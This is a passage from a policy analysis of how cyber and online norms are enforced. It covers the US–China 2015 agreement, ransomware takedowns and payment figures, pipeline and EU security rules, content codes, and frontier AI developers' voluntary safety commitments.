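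If enough states ratify the UN Cybercrime Convention, investigators will have contacts on call around the clock in many countries outside the Budapest Convention, and a way to have data there preserved before someone deletes it. Governments could also use these channels against journalists and dissidents. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China and Russia already want to extend the treaty, although states have not agreed on how far outside groups may take part in its meetings. China's proposal could make advertising, technical and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. The EU opposes treaty duties that fall directly on private parties. Anjum and Abdalla argue that states should first find out what the existing text can't do.

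Both conventions deal with crimes that people commit. Neither gives a victim state a way to punish another government for its own operations.

### The US–China agreement of 2015

The best evidence that a threat can make a government respect a cyber norm comes from an agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on 25 September 2015. The two presidents promised that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. Spying for national security remained acceptable. The United States gave up little, since it maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies. G20 leaders endorsed the same rule in November.

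The United States had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. It charged the five officers in May 2014 and issued the sanctions order in April 2015. In late August 2015, the press reported that the government was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's state visit, Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on relations. Xi could therefore expect sanctions on Chinese companies around the time of his visit, when they would be particularly embarrassing.

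FireEye charted how many networks of companies and other organisations the 72 groups were inside each month. The number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Over the whole period, from early 2013, FireEye identified 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States. Thirteen groups were still breaking into American, European and Japanese companies after the agreement, compared with the 60 to 70 Chinese groups FireEye had tracked in 2013.

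The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their agreement. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. The agreement cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Some of the apparent fall may also be due to late detection. FireEye could count only the break-ins that it or its customers found, and in 2015 the typical victim took about five months to notice an intruder. Some break-ins from the spring of 2016 would have been found only after FireEye published in June. This delay could explain the very low counts in the final months, but not the decline through 2014 and 2015.

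Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. Greg Austin, a scholar of Chinese cyber policy, said in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* that China had probably moved from stealing everything it could to stealing selected items. Later, in December 2018, American prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, in a campaign the prosecutors said had begun around 2014. This case fits the explanation, because one such break-in can open the networks of many clients and set off far fewer alarms than breaking into each client separately.

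The hackers may instead have moved to targets in other countries, which would still have been a success for the United States. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab described a flurry of new spying on Russian, Indian, Japanese and South Korean targets. One group had apparently switched from American energy companies to Russian government offices.

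FireEye's accounts suggest that at least part of the change was real. A company that sells protection from hackers has no obvious reason to play down the threat, and the change in attacks was costing it money. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that FireEye cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, and said that incidents had become smaller and quicker to clean up. However, smaller incidents would also fit Austin's explanation.

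The timing of the decline fits the 2014 indictments better than Mandiant's exposure of Unit 61398, because the monthly count was still above 70 fourteen months after Mandiant's report. But it fits Xi's domestic reforms nearly as well. He was cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, and in February 2014 he put himself in charge of a new body for internet security. A leader who wanted control over his hackers had reason to stop them working for local businesses on the side, regardless of American pressure. The reorganisation that put the army's cyber forces under a single command came at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline. FireEye credited the reforms, the exposure and the American pressure together, and their effects can't be separated using a single series of monthly counts. The threat of sanctions explains why China signed better than it explains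 why the break-ins fell.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and the charges against the two men followed a month later. By then the United States had already imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so those tariffs were no longer much of a threat.

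Even the breach of the 2015 promise is hard to prove in individual cases. Google Cloud's profile of APT40, a Chinese group, describes spying on engineering, transport and defence firms to help modernise China's navy. Stolen navigation technology can go into a warship or a commercial product, and only the commercial use would break the promise. FireEye said of its own cases that an outsider often can't tell which kind of theft it was without knowing who ends up using the data.

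### Companies in court

Private companies also attack criminal infrastructure, with a judge's permission. Microsoft established the method in 2010 against Waledac, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one criminal's control). It sued 27 unnamed defendants in a Virginia court and asked the judge to act without warning them, since they would otherwise have moved their servers. The judge ordered the company that runs the .com registry to cut off 277 web addresses that the criminals used to send commands. In later cases, courts have handed the addresses to Microsoft, so that infected computers contact its servers and it can help find the victims. The defendants rarely appear, so the court rules against them by default.

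The arrangement divides the work much as co-regulation does. The company investigates and pays for it, while the court decides whether the evidence is good enough and compels third parties to obey. The company also chooses the targets, and it will prefer criminals who harm its own customers or misuse its trademarks.

Criminals who remain free can rebuild. In October 2020 Microsoft disabled 94 percent of the servers of another botnet, Trickbot, in about a week, but its operators kept working. In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments took down some 2,300 web addresses belonging to Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Chainalysis notes that criminals used Lumma to gain access for ransomware attacks. The security firm Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity return to roughly its usual level by July.

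### LockBit and the ransom figures

LockBit's developers rented their ransomware to "affiliates", who carried out the attacks and shared the proceeds with them. In February 2024 police from ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took over LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos. *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), a report by the American intelligence centre CTIIC, lists two arrests in Poland and Ukraine, more than 200 frozen cryptocurrency accounts and more than 7,000 seized keys for unlocking victims' data. In May the police named Dmitry Khoroshev as LockBit's alleged leader, and the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him, but he remains free in Russia.

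LockBit was back online within days of the police seizing its machines, but payments to it fell by 79 percent in the second half of 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. The police had also found that LockBit kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted, which made paying look pointless, and they let its affiliates know that they had been identified. The sanctions on Khoroshev then made any payment legally risky.

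The totals for all gangs are less clear. Chainalysis traces payments through cryptocurrency records. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) adds up what American financial institutions reported to the Treasury. CTIIC counts attacks worldwide, mostly from the gangs' own announcements. The Chainalysis figure for 2023 and its first estimate for 2024 come from The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions*.

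| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Payments reported to FinCEN | Attacks counted by CTIIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | $1.1 billion | 4,591 |
| 2024 | $813 million, later revised to $892 million | $734 million | 5,289 |
| 2025 | $820 million (first estimate) | – | – |

Both series of payments fell by roughly a third in 2024, and FinCEN linked the fall to the operations against LockBit and, in December 2023, against another gang, ALPHV. Those two gangs had taken about $650 million of the payments reported to FinCEN over three years, more than any others. But ALPHV kept operating after the FBI's action against it. Two months later one of its affiliates attacked Change Healthcare, an American payments processor, and extorted a $22 million ransom. ALPHV's leaders kept the affiliate's share, faked a police takedown and disappeared. Some of the fall in 2024 therefore came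 from this fraud within the gang.

The fall also came late in the year. Payments in the first half of 2024 were on course for a record, partly because of that ransom and one of $75 million paid by a Fortune 50 company, the largest known. Payments had also dipped in 2022 and then rebounded, so one year of lower payments is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

Chainalysis reports that ransomware payments fell by 8 percent in 2025, but it compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Comparing the first estimates for both years gives a rise of about 1 percent. Chainalysis expects its 2025 total to reach $900 million or more as it identifies further payments, and ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes that Chainalysis's total for 2022 rose by 24 percent in this way. The drop in 2024 seems to have lasted, but there is no good evidence yet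 of another in 2025.

Attacks have meanwhile increased, judging by the gangs' own claims. The number of victims they announced rose by 50 percent in 2025, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 in the first half of 2026, up 45 percent on a year earlier. But gangs also repost old victims and invent new ones. Another count for the same six months, reproduced by Breached.Company (2026), lists 4,217 attacks, of which the victims had confirmed only 484.

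Estimates of how many victims pay differ just as widely. Chainalysis puts the share at a record low of 28 percent for 2025. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security vendor Sophos, finds that 48 percent of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data, about the same as in earlier years. Some of that gap comes from counting different victims, since many on the gangs' lists never had their data encrypted.

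Ransoms are also a poor measure of harm. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did about $2.5 billion in damage, three times what all the gangs together received in ransoms that year. Disruption has probably not made crime more expensive, either. Hackers who break into companies and sell the access charged an average of $1,427 in early 2023 and $439 three years later.

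### Whether penalties deter

Researchers have better data on smaller offenders. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied services that knock a website offline for a few dollars, comparing five years of attack records with the dates of police operations and court cases. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single service reduced attacks briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the seizure of many sites cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. The longest effect, 13 weeks, came after a private hacking forum closed the section where these services advertised.

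No comparable study exists for state hackers. Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams judged in 2018 that the American strategy of indicting Chinese hackers had failed, because the theft continued and charges without arrests could make the United States look weak. The record since then supports their view that the indictments failed to deter hacking. It doesn't settle whether the 2014 charges, which were new at the time and backed by a threat of sanctions, helped bring about the 2015 agreement.

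### What made the difference

In nearly all these cases, governments could not reach the people giving the orders, so the outcome depended on whether a government could withhold or disrupt something those people needed. China's leaders wanted access to American markets and a successful state visit. LockBit needed servers in Europe, affiliates who trusted it and victims who were allowed to pay. The Russian state pays Sandworm's officers, and it has been under Western sanctions since 2014 and has little to lose from one more listing. Under the compliance condition, better attribution raises the chance of getting caught, but that does little to improve compliance when the penalty is close to zero.

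Speed mattered most against criminals. A gang can rent new servers in days, and the effects that Collier and colleagues measured wore off within about three months, so police have to repeat their operations. Operation Cronos had two more phases in 2024 for this reason. Against states, the timing of a threat mattered more than how quickly it followed the offence. Obama made his threat years after the thefts started, but just before a visit that Xi cared about.

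Companies were involved in both successful and failed enforcement. They traced the thefts to Unit 61398, tracked LockBit's money and shut down command servers that no single police force could have reached. They have documented Sandworm's attacks in detail for a decade, but the attacks have continued.

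## How internet companies and infrastructure operators moved from voluntary codes to legal duties

Many hackers live where a government cannot reach them, but it can usually regulate the companies they attack. It can therefore make the operators of networks, pipelines and platforms responsible for protecting the public. For years after the internet opened to business, most governments only asked these operators to do so voluntarily. According to an opinion article in The National, the industry was changing too fast for governments to impose rigid rules while they were still trying to understand it. Infrastructure operators and online platforms now have legal duties, while the companies that sell domain names still operate mainly under private contracts.

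### Domain names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. A single file at the top of the directory, the root zone, lists every ending (.com, .org and so on) and the servers that handle lookups for it. ICANN has contracts with the company that runs each general-purpose ending and with each registrar, a company that sells names to the public. Registrars must pass ICANN's rules on to their customers. Since 1999, for example, a rule that no parliament voted on has required anyone buying a .com name to accept that a private panel may transfer it to a trademark owner if the buyer registered it in bad faith.

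A registrar that breaks its contract can lose its accreditation and, with it, the right to sell these names. ICANN withdrew RegisterFly's accreditation in 2007, after customers had complained for months about losing their names, and moved hundreds of thousands of names to a competitor. Under the compliance condition, such a firm has strong reasons to obey. Customers notice when names stop working, exclusion ends the business, and compliance is a small burden because every operator wants a name to lead to the same place everywhere. Vermeer suggests that the early internet may be the best example of governance led by the private sector. The US government paid for the first research, became an early customer and largely left the design to others.

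ICANN had no regulator, but governments and courts backed it. Until October 2016 the US Commerce Department had to approve changes to the root zone. ICANN went to court to get RegisterFly's customer records. In 2020 it blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, two weeks after California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, urged it to.

The contracts have been less effective where registrars' interests differ from the public's. Registrars earn money from domain names that criminals buy, and their contracts did not clearly require them to act against names used for phishing and malware until they were amended in April 2024. Private control can also block what governments want. Vermeer gives the example of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards and once refused an American request to change them to make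 lawful surveillance easier.

### Pipelines

In 2012 the US Senate blocked a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, even though its sponsors had made its standards voluntary to satisfy business groups. President Obama then told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory standards agency, to draw up a framework with industry. The framework, published in February 2014, sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), lists outcomes under each, and points to existing technical standards for achieving them. A company compares its current practice with its target and plans how to close the gap, but does not have to report the result to anyone.

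The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also screens airline passengers, was responsible for pipeline security. It relied on voluntary guidelines, and in 2014 its pipeline branch had the equivalent of one full-time employee. GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in 2021 that the guidelines lacked key strategies for limiting the damage from an attack.

In May 2021 criminals using ransomware called DarkSide entered Colonial Pipeline's business network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut down its pipeline for five days. The pipeline carries about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It had earlier postponed a voluntary security review by the TSA, citing the pandemic and an office move.

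The TSA issued its first binding directive within three weeks. It required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents, keep a security coordinator on call around the clock, and assess their own practices for gaps, according to *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) from DHS, the TSA's parent department. A second directive in July required technical measures, a contingency plan and a yearly third-party review of network design. The TSA could move this fast because a statute lets it issue emergency directives without public consultation. These directives lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies them.

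The TSA then spent a year revising the rules. Operators complained that measures designed for office computers did not suit the equipment that runs pumps and valves, and The Record reports that their backlash forced the agency to allow more flexibility. The TSA changed the deadlines for installing software updates in December 2021. In May 2022 it gave companies 24 hours to report an incident instead of 12.

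In July 2022 the TSA replaced the prescribed measures with four required outcomes. An operator had to be able to keep its pipeline controls running safely if its office network was compromised. It also had to keep unauthorised people out of critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and fix software flaws promptly, starting with the riskiest. TSA (2022) explained that "every company is different" and that it would check the outcomes by monitoring and auditing. Each operator had to submit a plan describing its own measures for the agency's approval.

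This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because TSA inspectors check the company against its own approved plan. It also deals with vague standards as he proposed, since a company that promised to install updates within 30 days cannot later argue that 90 days was reasonable.

The state's own checking was weaker. The department's inspector general found in a 2023 audit, summarised by HSToday, that several critical operators had missed one or more requirements of the July 2021 directive. The TSA had used action plans and warning notices, which belong near the base of the enforcement pyramid, but it could not easily tell which requirements remained unmet because it had no formal system for tracking them. In January 2024, GAO found that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet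 pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*.

Neither audit measured whether attackers now break into fewer pipeline operators' systems. The directives cover only about a hundred operators, and shutdowns as large as Colonial's are so rare that counting them would not reveal an effect for many years.

The inspector general also asked the TSA to make the duties permanent. In November 2024 the agency proposed to do so for pipelines and railways in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024). The proposal draws on NIST's framework, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Proposed TSA rule would establish cyber risk management programs for pipelines, railroads*, so a text that companies had once been free to ignore would become the basis for a binding rule. According to CyberScoop, many trade organisations had disliked the 2021 directives, but the American Gas Association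 commended the new proposal. By then pipeline operators had been meeting similar requirements for three years, which probably made a permanent version easier to accept. The next version of the directive, which took effect in May 2025 according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), was still temporary.

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 said that voluntary approaches had brought real improvements, but that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". Agencies without clear legal authority found it difficult to impose such requirements. The day after the strategy appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, arguing that the agency had overstepped its powers. A federal court suspended the instruction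 in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

### From NIS to NIS2

The EU made security a legal duty earlier but left much of the detail to its member states. Its first Network and Information Security Directive (NIS), from 2016, required operators of essential services such as energy, transport and health to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. Each country decided which companies this covered, so a company could have strict duties in one country and none in a neighbouring one. One country identified 20 operators, while Finland identified 10,897. Penalties also varied. The binding directive therefore led to much the same inconsistency that the American strategy blamed on voluntary rules.

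NIS2, which the EU adopted in December 2022, removes most of that discretion. It covers nearly all medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors and lists minimum measures, including multi-factor authentication where appropriate. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important operators must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Managers must personally approve the security measures and can be liable for failures.

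Most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27. Poland, one of the 19, still had not passed its law that December, when attackers exploited the lack of multi-factor authentication at its wind and solar farms. Passing the law on time might not have stopped them, since the smallest sites could have fallen below the size threshold.

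### Incident reporting

Regulators need to know about security failures to judge how secure companies are, and the United States long relied on companies to volunteer this information. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* cites a 2020 inspector general's report, which found that many companies had joined a federal scheme for sharing data about cyber threats but few had shared anything useful. A company that reports a break-in risks punishment and bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to others. In late 2020, Russian hackers had access to the networks of several government departments through software made by SolarWinds. The government learned of this because FireEye found the same hackers in its own network and chose to disclose the breach.

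Voluntary reporting can work under other conditions. CSIS points to American aviation, where companies send incident reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, rather than directly to regulators or competitors. Mitre shares the reports anonymously, and CSIS credits the system with significant improvements in safety.

Congress made reporting cyber incidents a legal duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Companies must report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can subpoena a company that does not report. Regulators may not punish a company on the basis of its report alone, which removes one reason to hide an incident.

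The duties begin only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect, which had not happened by mid-November 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that the agency had already missed the statutory deadline. It then missed its new September target. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. On 9 November, CISA had published an improved form for voluntary reports. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start of the duties.

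Much of the delay comes from the rule's breadth. The 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Companies objected that it would flood CISA with trivial reports, duplicate other reporting duties and collect sensitive details from victims (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA held another round of public meetings in spring 2026. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has since promised that the final rule will fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). CISA may also have less to offer the companies that report, because it is rolling back services for critical infrastructure (Alger, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, 2026).

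The TSA wrote its first rules in weeks for about a hundred operators and corrected them afterwards. CISA has spent more than four years on a rule for about 300,000. The faster method produced worse rules at first, but it gave operators specific duties to meet and object to while the TSA corrected them.

The best estimate of reporting laws' effects comes from older laws that require companies to tell customers when someone steals their personal data. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. Breach notification laws work partly by embarrassing the company and warning the victims. CIRCIA reports go to the government in confidence, so the estimate is a poor guide to their effect.

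### The EU's hate-speech code

Rules for online content developed differently because platforms had to judge what millions of other people wrote. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a code of conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove content where necessary. The code had no penalties, but outsiders tested whether the companies kept their promise.

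In each test, civil society groups and a few public bodies spent about six weeks reporting posts they considered illegal under national law, and recorded what the companies did. For the seventh round, 36 organisations in 21 countries sent 3,634 notices, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). They sent 869 through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", groups whose reports the platforms handle separately, and the rest as ordinary users.

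| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed, all companies | Removed by Facebook | Removed by YouTube | Removed by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
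| November 2022 | 64% | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

The removal rate more than doubled within 14 months of the first results. The companies had reason to fear a law if it did not rise. Věra Jourová, the responsible commissioner, warned them in December 2016 that they would have to act quickly to show that the voluntary approach could work. In June 2017, Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to handle complaints about illegal posts. Because the code, the published scores and the threat of legislation came at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

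Companies' performance under the EU code of conduct on hate speech fell from 2021. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) recorded lower averages for speed and removal, although TikTok, tested for the first time, removed 80 percent. The next year, the Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) called the results a "slowdown in progress". The average removal rate held steady that year only because YouTube removed a larger share than in 2021. Without that increase, the average would have dropped to roughly 60 percent.

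One explanation is that companies could no longer prevent legislation by scoring well. The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act, a binding law for online platforms, in December 2020, a few months before the sixth test. This explanation fits the theory of the enforcement pyramid, but the timing is the only evidence for it, and the pandemic had also disrupted human moderators' work.

The groups also chose which posts to report, so the sample changed every year, and one year's posts may have been harder to judge than another's. In 2022 companies removed 70 percent of posts that called for murder or violence, and 59 percent of those that used defamatory words or pictures about a group. The removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for notices from trusted flaggers than for those from ordinary users, up from 13.5 points a year earlier. Groups sometimes used the trusted channel to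 report a post again after a company had ignored their first notice, so the two sets of posts were not identical. Even so, the overall removal rate is probably higher than the rate for posts reported by ordinary users.

### The disinformation code and the Digital Services Act

A second EU code, on disinformation, began in 2018 with Facebook, Google and Twitter among the signatories. A panel of media organisations, researchers and fact-checkers reviewed the industry's draft and found that it contained "no measurable objectives". The companies adopted it anyway, then reported on their own performance in formats that were hard to compare. A stronger version in June 2022 had 44 commitments and common reporting measures. Twitter (now X), by then owned by Elon Musk, left in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, replied that the company could not escape regulation by leaving, because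 the Digital Services Act would soon apply to it.

The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against illegal hate speech online*, some of the Act's duties address weaknesses that the hate-speech tests had exposed. Platforms must give users a clear way to report illegal content, give priority to trusted flaggers and inform people of the platform's decision. In the 2022 test, YouTube told people who reported content what it had decided in only 13.5 percent of cases. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create.

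The European Commission announced the integration of a revised hate-speech code into this system on 20 January 2025, and the disinformation code followed on 1 July. Joining remains voluntary, but a company that follows a code can use this as evidence that it is reducing risks, and independent auditors check its commitments every year. When deciding whether a company has broken the Act, the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join. The EU later gave its code for AI models a similar legal role.

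Companies' promises did not become more ambitious once they had legal backing. Under the revised hate-speech code, companies should review at least two-thirds of the monitors' notices within 24 hours, although they had reviewed 90 percent that quickly in 2020. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not adopt the disinformation code's fact-checking commitments. Companies may promise less when an auditor will check their commitments and a regulator can use the findings.

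The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who had been verified, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to data. X was not penalised for leaving the disinformation code, and the decision did not concern false posts. On the same day, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising archive without a fine after the company made legally binding promises to fix it. Treating the two companies differently follows Ayres and Braithwaite's tit-for-tat rule. But the case against X took almost two years, so X gained plenty of time by resisting.

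### Australia's power to refuse

Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 lets industry draft its own rules but gives a regulator the power to approve or replace them. The eSafety Commissioner asks trade associations to write codes for each part of the online industry, such as social media, search engines or hosting, and sets a deadline. The Commissioner then decides whether each code gives the community appropriate safeguards. A code that passes goes on a public register, and the Commissioner can enforce it against every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help write it. If a code fails, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. Breaches can cost a company up to A$49.5 million.

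The first codes dealt with the worst material, including child sexual abuse and terrorist content. In June 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five of them and refused two, one for email and messaging and the other for websites, apps and online file storage. She objected that the two drafts did not require services to look for child abuse images that the authorities had already identified, although such images often circulate through private messages and storage accounts. She held back an eighth code, for search engines, because Microsoft and Google had started adding generative AI to search after the associations wrote their draft. The industry revised it, and she registered the new version that September.

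The regulator wrote its own standards to replace the two codes it had rejected. Apple and privacy groups warned that the drafts could force companies to weaken encryption, and the regulator stated in the final text that they did not have to. The standards took effect in December 2024, eighteen months after the refusal. Until then, the services concerned had neither a code nor a standard to follow.

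### What made industry drafting work

The cases differ in whether companies had a deadline, whether a public authority could reject their draft, and whether someone independent measured the results.

| Arrangement | Deadline for the company or industry | Who could reject the draft | Who measured the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pipeline plans, 2022 | About three months to submit a plan | The TSA | The TSA, with poor tracking |
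| EU hate-speech code, 2016 | 24 hours to review most notices | Nobody, though the Commission took part in the talks | Civil society groups, with a common method |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | None for specific results | Nobody; an expert panel could only criticise | Mostly the companies |
| Australian codes, 2021 Act | A date for each draft | The eSafety Commissioner | The regulator, largely from company reports |

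The disinformation code and the Australian drafts show the value of the power to reject an industry's draft. In both cases, knowledgeable outsiders told the industry that its text was too weak. The European critics could only publish their opinion, so the weak text went ahead, whereas the Australian critic was the regulator, which could replace the text. The threat of replacement also seems to have helped with the search-engine code, which the industry rewrote in about three months.

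Independent tests showed that Twitter was removing less than half of what the groups reported while Facebook was removing most of it, and they also showed the later decline. Without those tests, the public would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Australia's system produces legally stronger codes but has no comparable repeated tests, so there is less evidence on whether the codes have changed what people encounter online. No arrangement in the table combined a firm deadline, a power to refuse and good measurement from the start, so the case for combining them rests on what went wrong when one was missing.

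### Suppressing speech through companies

Critics of content codes object that they let a government indirectly suppress speech that courts would not let it ban. A law banning an opinion can be challenged as unconstitutional, but when an official only urges platforms to be more responsible, there is no formal decision to appeal. The platform gains little from any single post and fears regulation, so it deletes the post under its own terms of service. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in 2018 that European pressure was leading to "censorship creep", in which definitions written for terrorist propaganda and hate speech expand to cover lawful criticism. Companies often apply their terms worldwide, so one region's preferences can spread to users who never voted for them.

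The hate-speech code was open to this objection because it told companies to check a notice against their own rules first and against national law only where necessary. Two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, left the Commission's talks with industry in protest when the code appeared. The tests also counted illegal posts that stayed up but not lawful posts that were taken down, so a company that deleted every reported post would have scored 100 percent.

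Defenders can reply that the code targeted speech that was already criminal, and that companies did not simply obey. In 2022 they left 36 percent of the reported posts online, and Facebook told the Commission that it disagreed with the groups about 15.5 percent of the notices it received. This is reasonable evidence that platforms made their own judgements in the tests, but it cannot show how many lawful posts they removed outside them.

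Another reply is that binding law protects speakers better than a voluntary code. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give reasons for removing a post, hear the user's complaint and take part in outside dispute settlement, though the outcome is not binding. Courts can also review formal orders, whereas neither a company nor a user could bring such a challenge against a commissioner's private request. In May 2024 an Australian court refused to extend an order requiring X to hide videos of a Sydney church stabbing from users worldwide. X has also challenged its €120 million fine in the EU's General Court.

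These replies have not settled the matter in the United States, where Democrats have generally wanted platforms to remove more and Republicans less, according to CSIS. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A month later, it dismissed a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts had harmed them, and it did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. Two of the campaigners run HateAid, a German group that had reported posts for the 2022 test.

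The objection is strongest against codes on disinformation, because most false statements are legal. Australia's government tried to extend its system to misinformation in 2024, with a bill that would have let another regulator approve industry codes and impose standards where those fell short. It withdrew the bill that November because it lacked the votes in the Senate.

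## Voluntary promises by frontier AI developers

Much like the platforms in 2016, frontier AI developers began with promises that no regulator could directly enforce. A voluntary promise carries no penalty of its own, so *F* is zero in the compliance condition, and a company keeps the promise only if *L*, everything else it would lose by breaking it, is at least as large as the cost of keeping it. Publicity should raise *L*, because customers, employees and journalists can compare what a company does with what it announced. Peer pressure should raise it further, because a company that breaks its promise stands out if its rivals kept theirs. Consumer-protection law can add a penalty, but only for promises that mislead customers.

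In July 2023 the White House obtained promises from seven companies on testing, security and transparency. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as an "important bridge to government action". President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

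### The Seoul commitments and how companies scored

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for rejecting weak ones.

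Ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the other 12 signatories' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks put a number on the risk the company would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would stop development. The scores measure the quality of the documents against a stricter standard than the Seoul text, not the share of promises each company kept. However, the failure to specify when development would stop falls short of the Seoul standard too.

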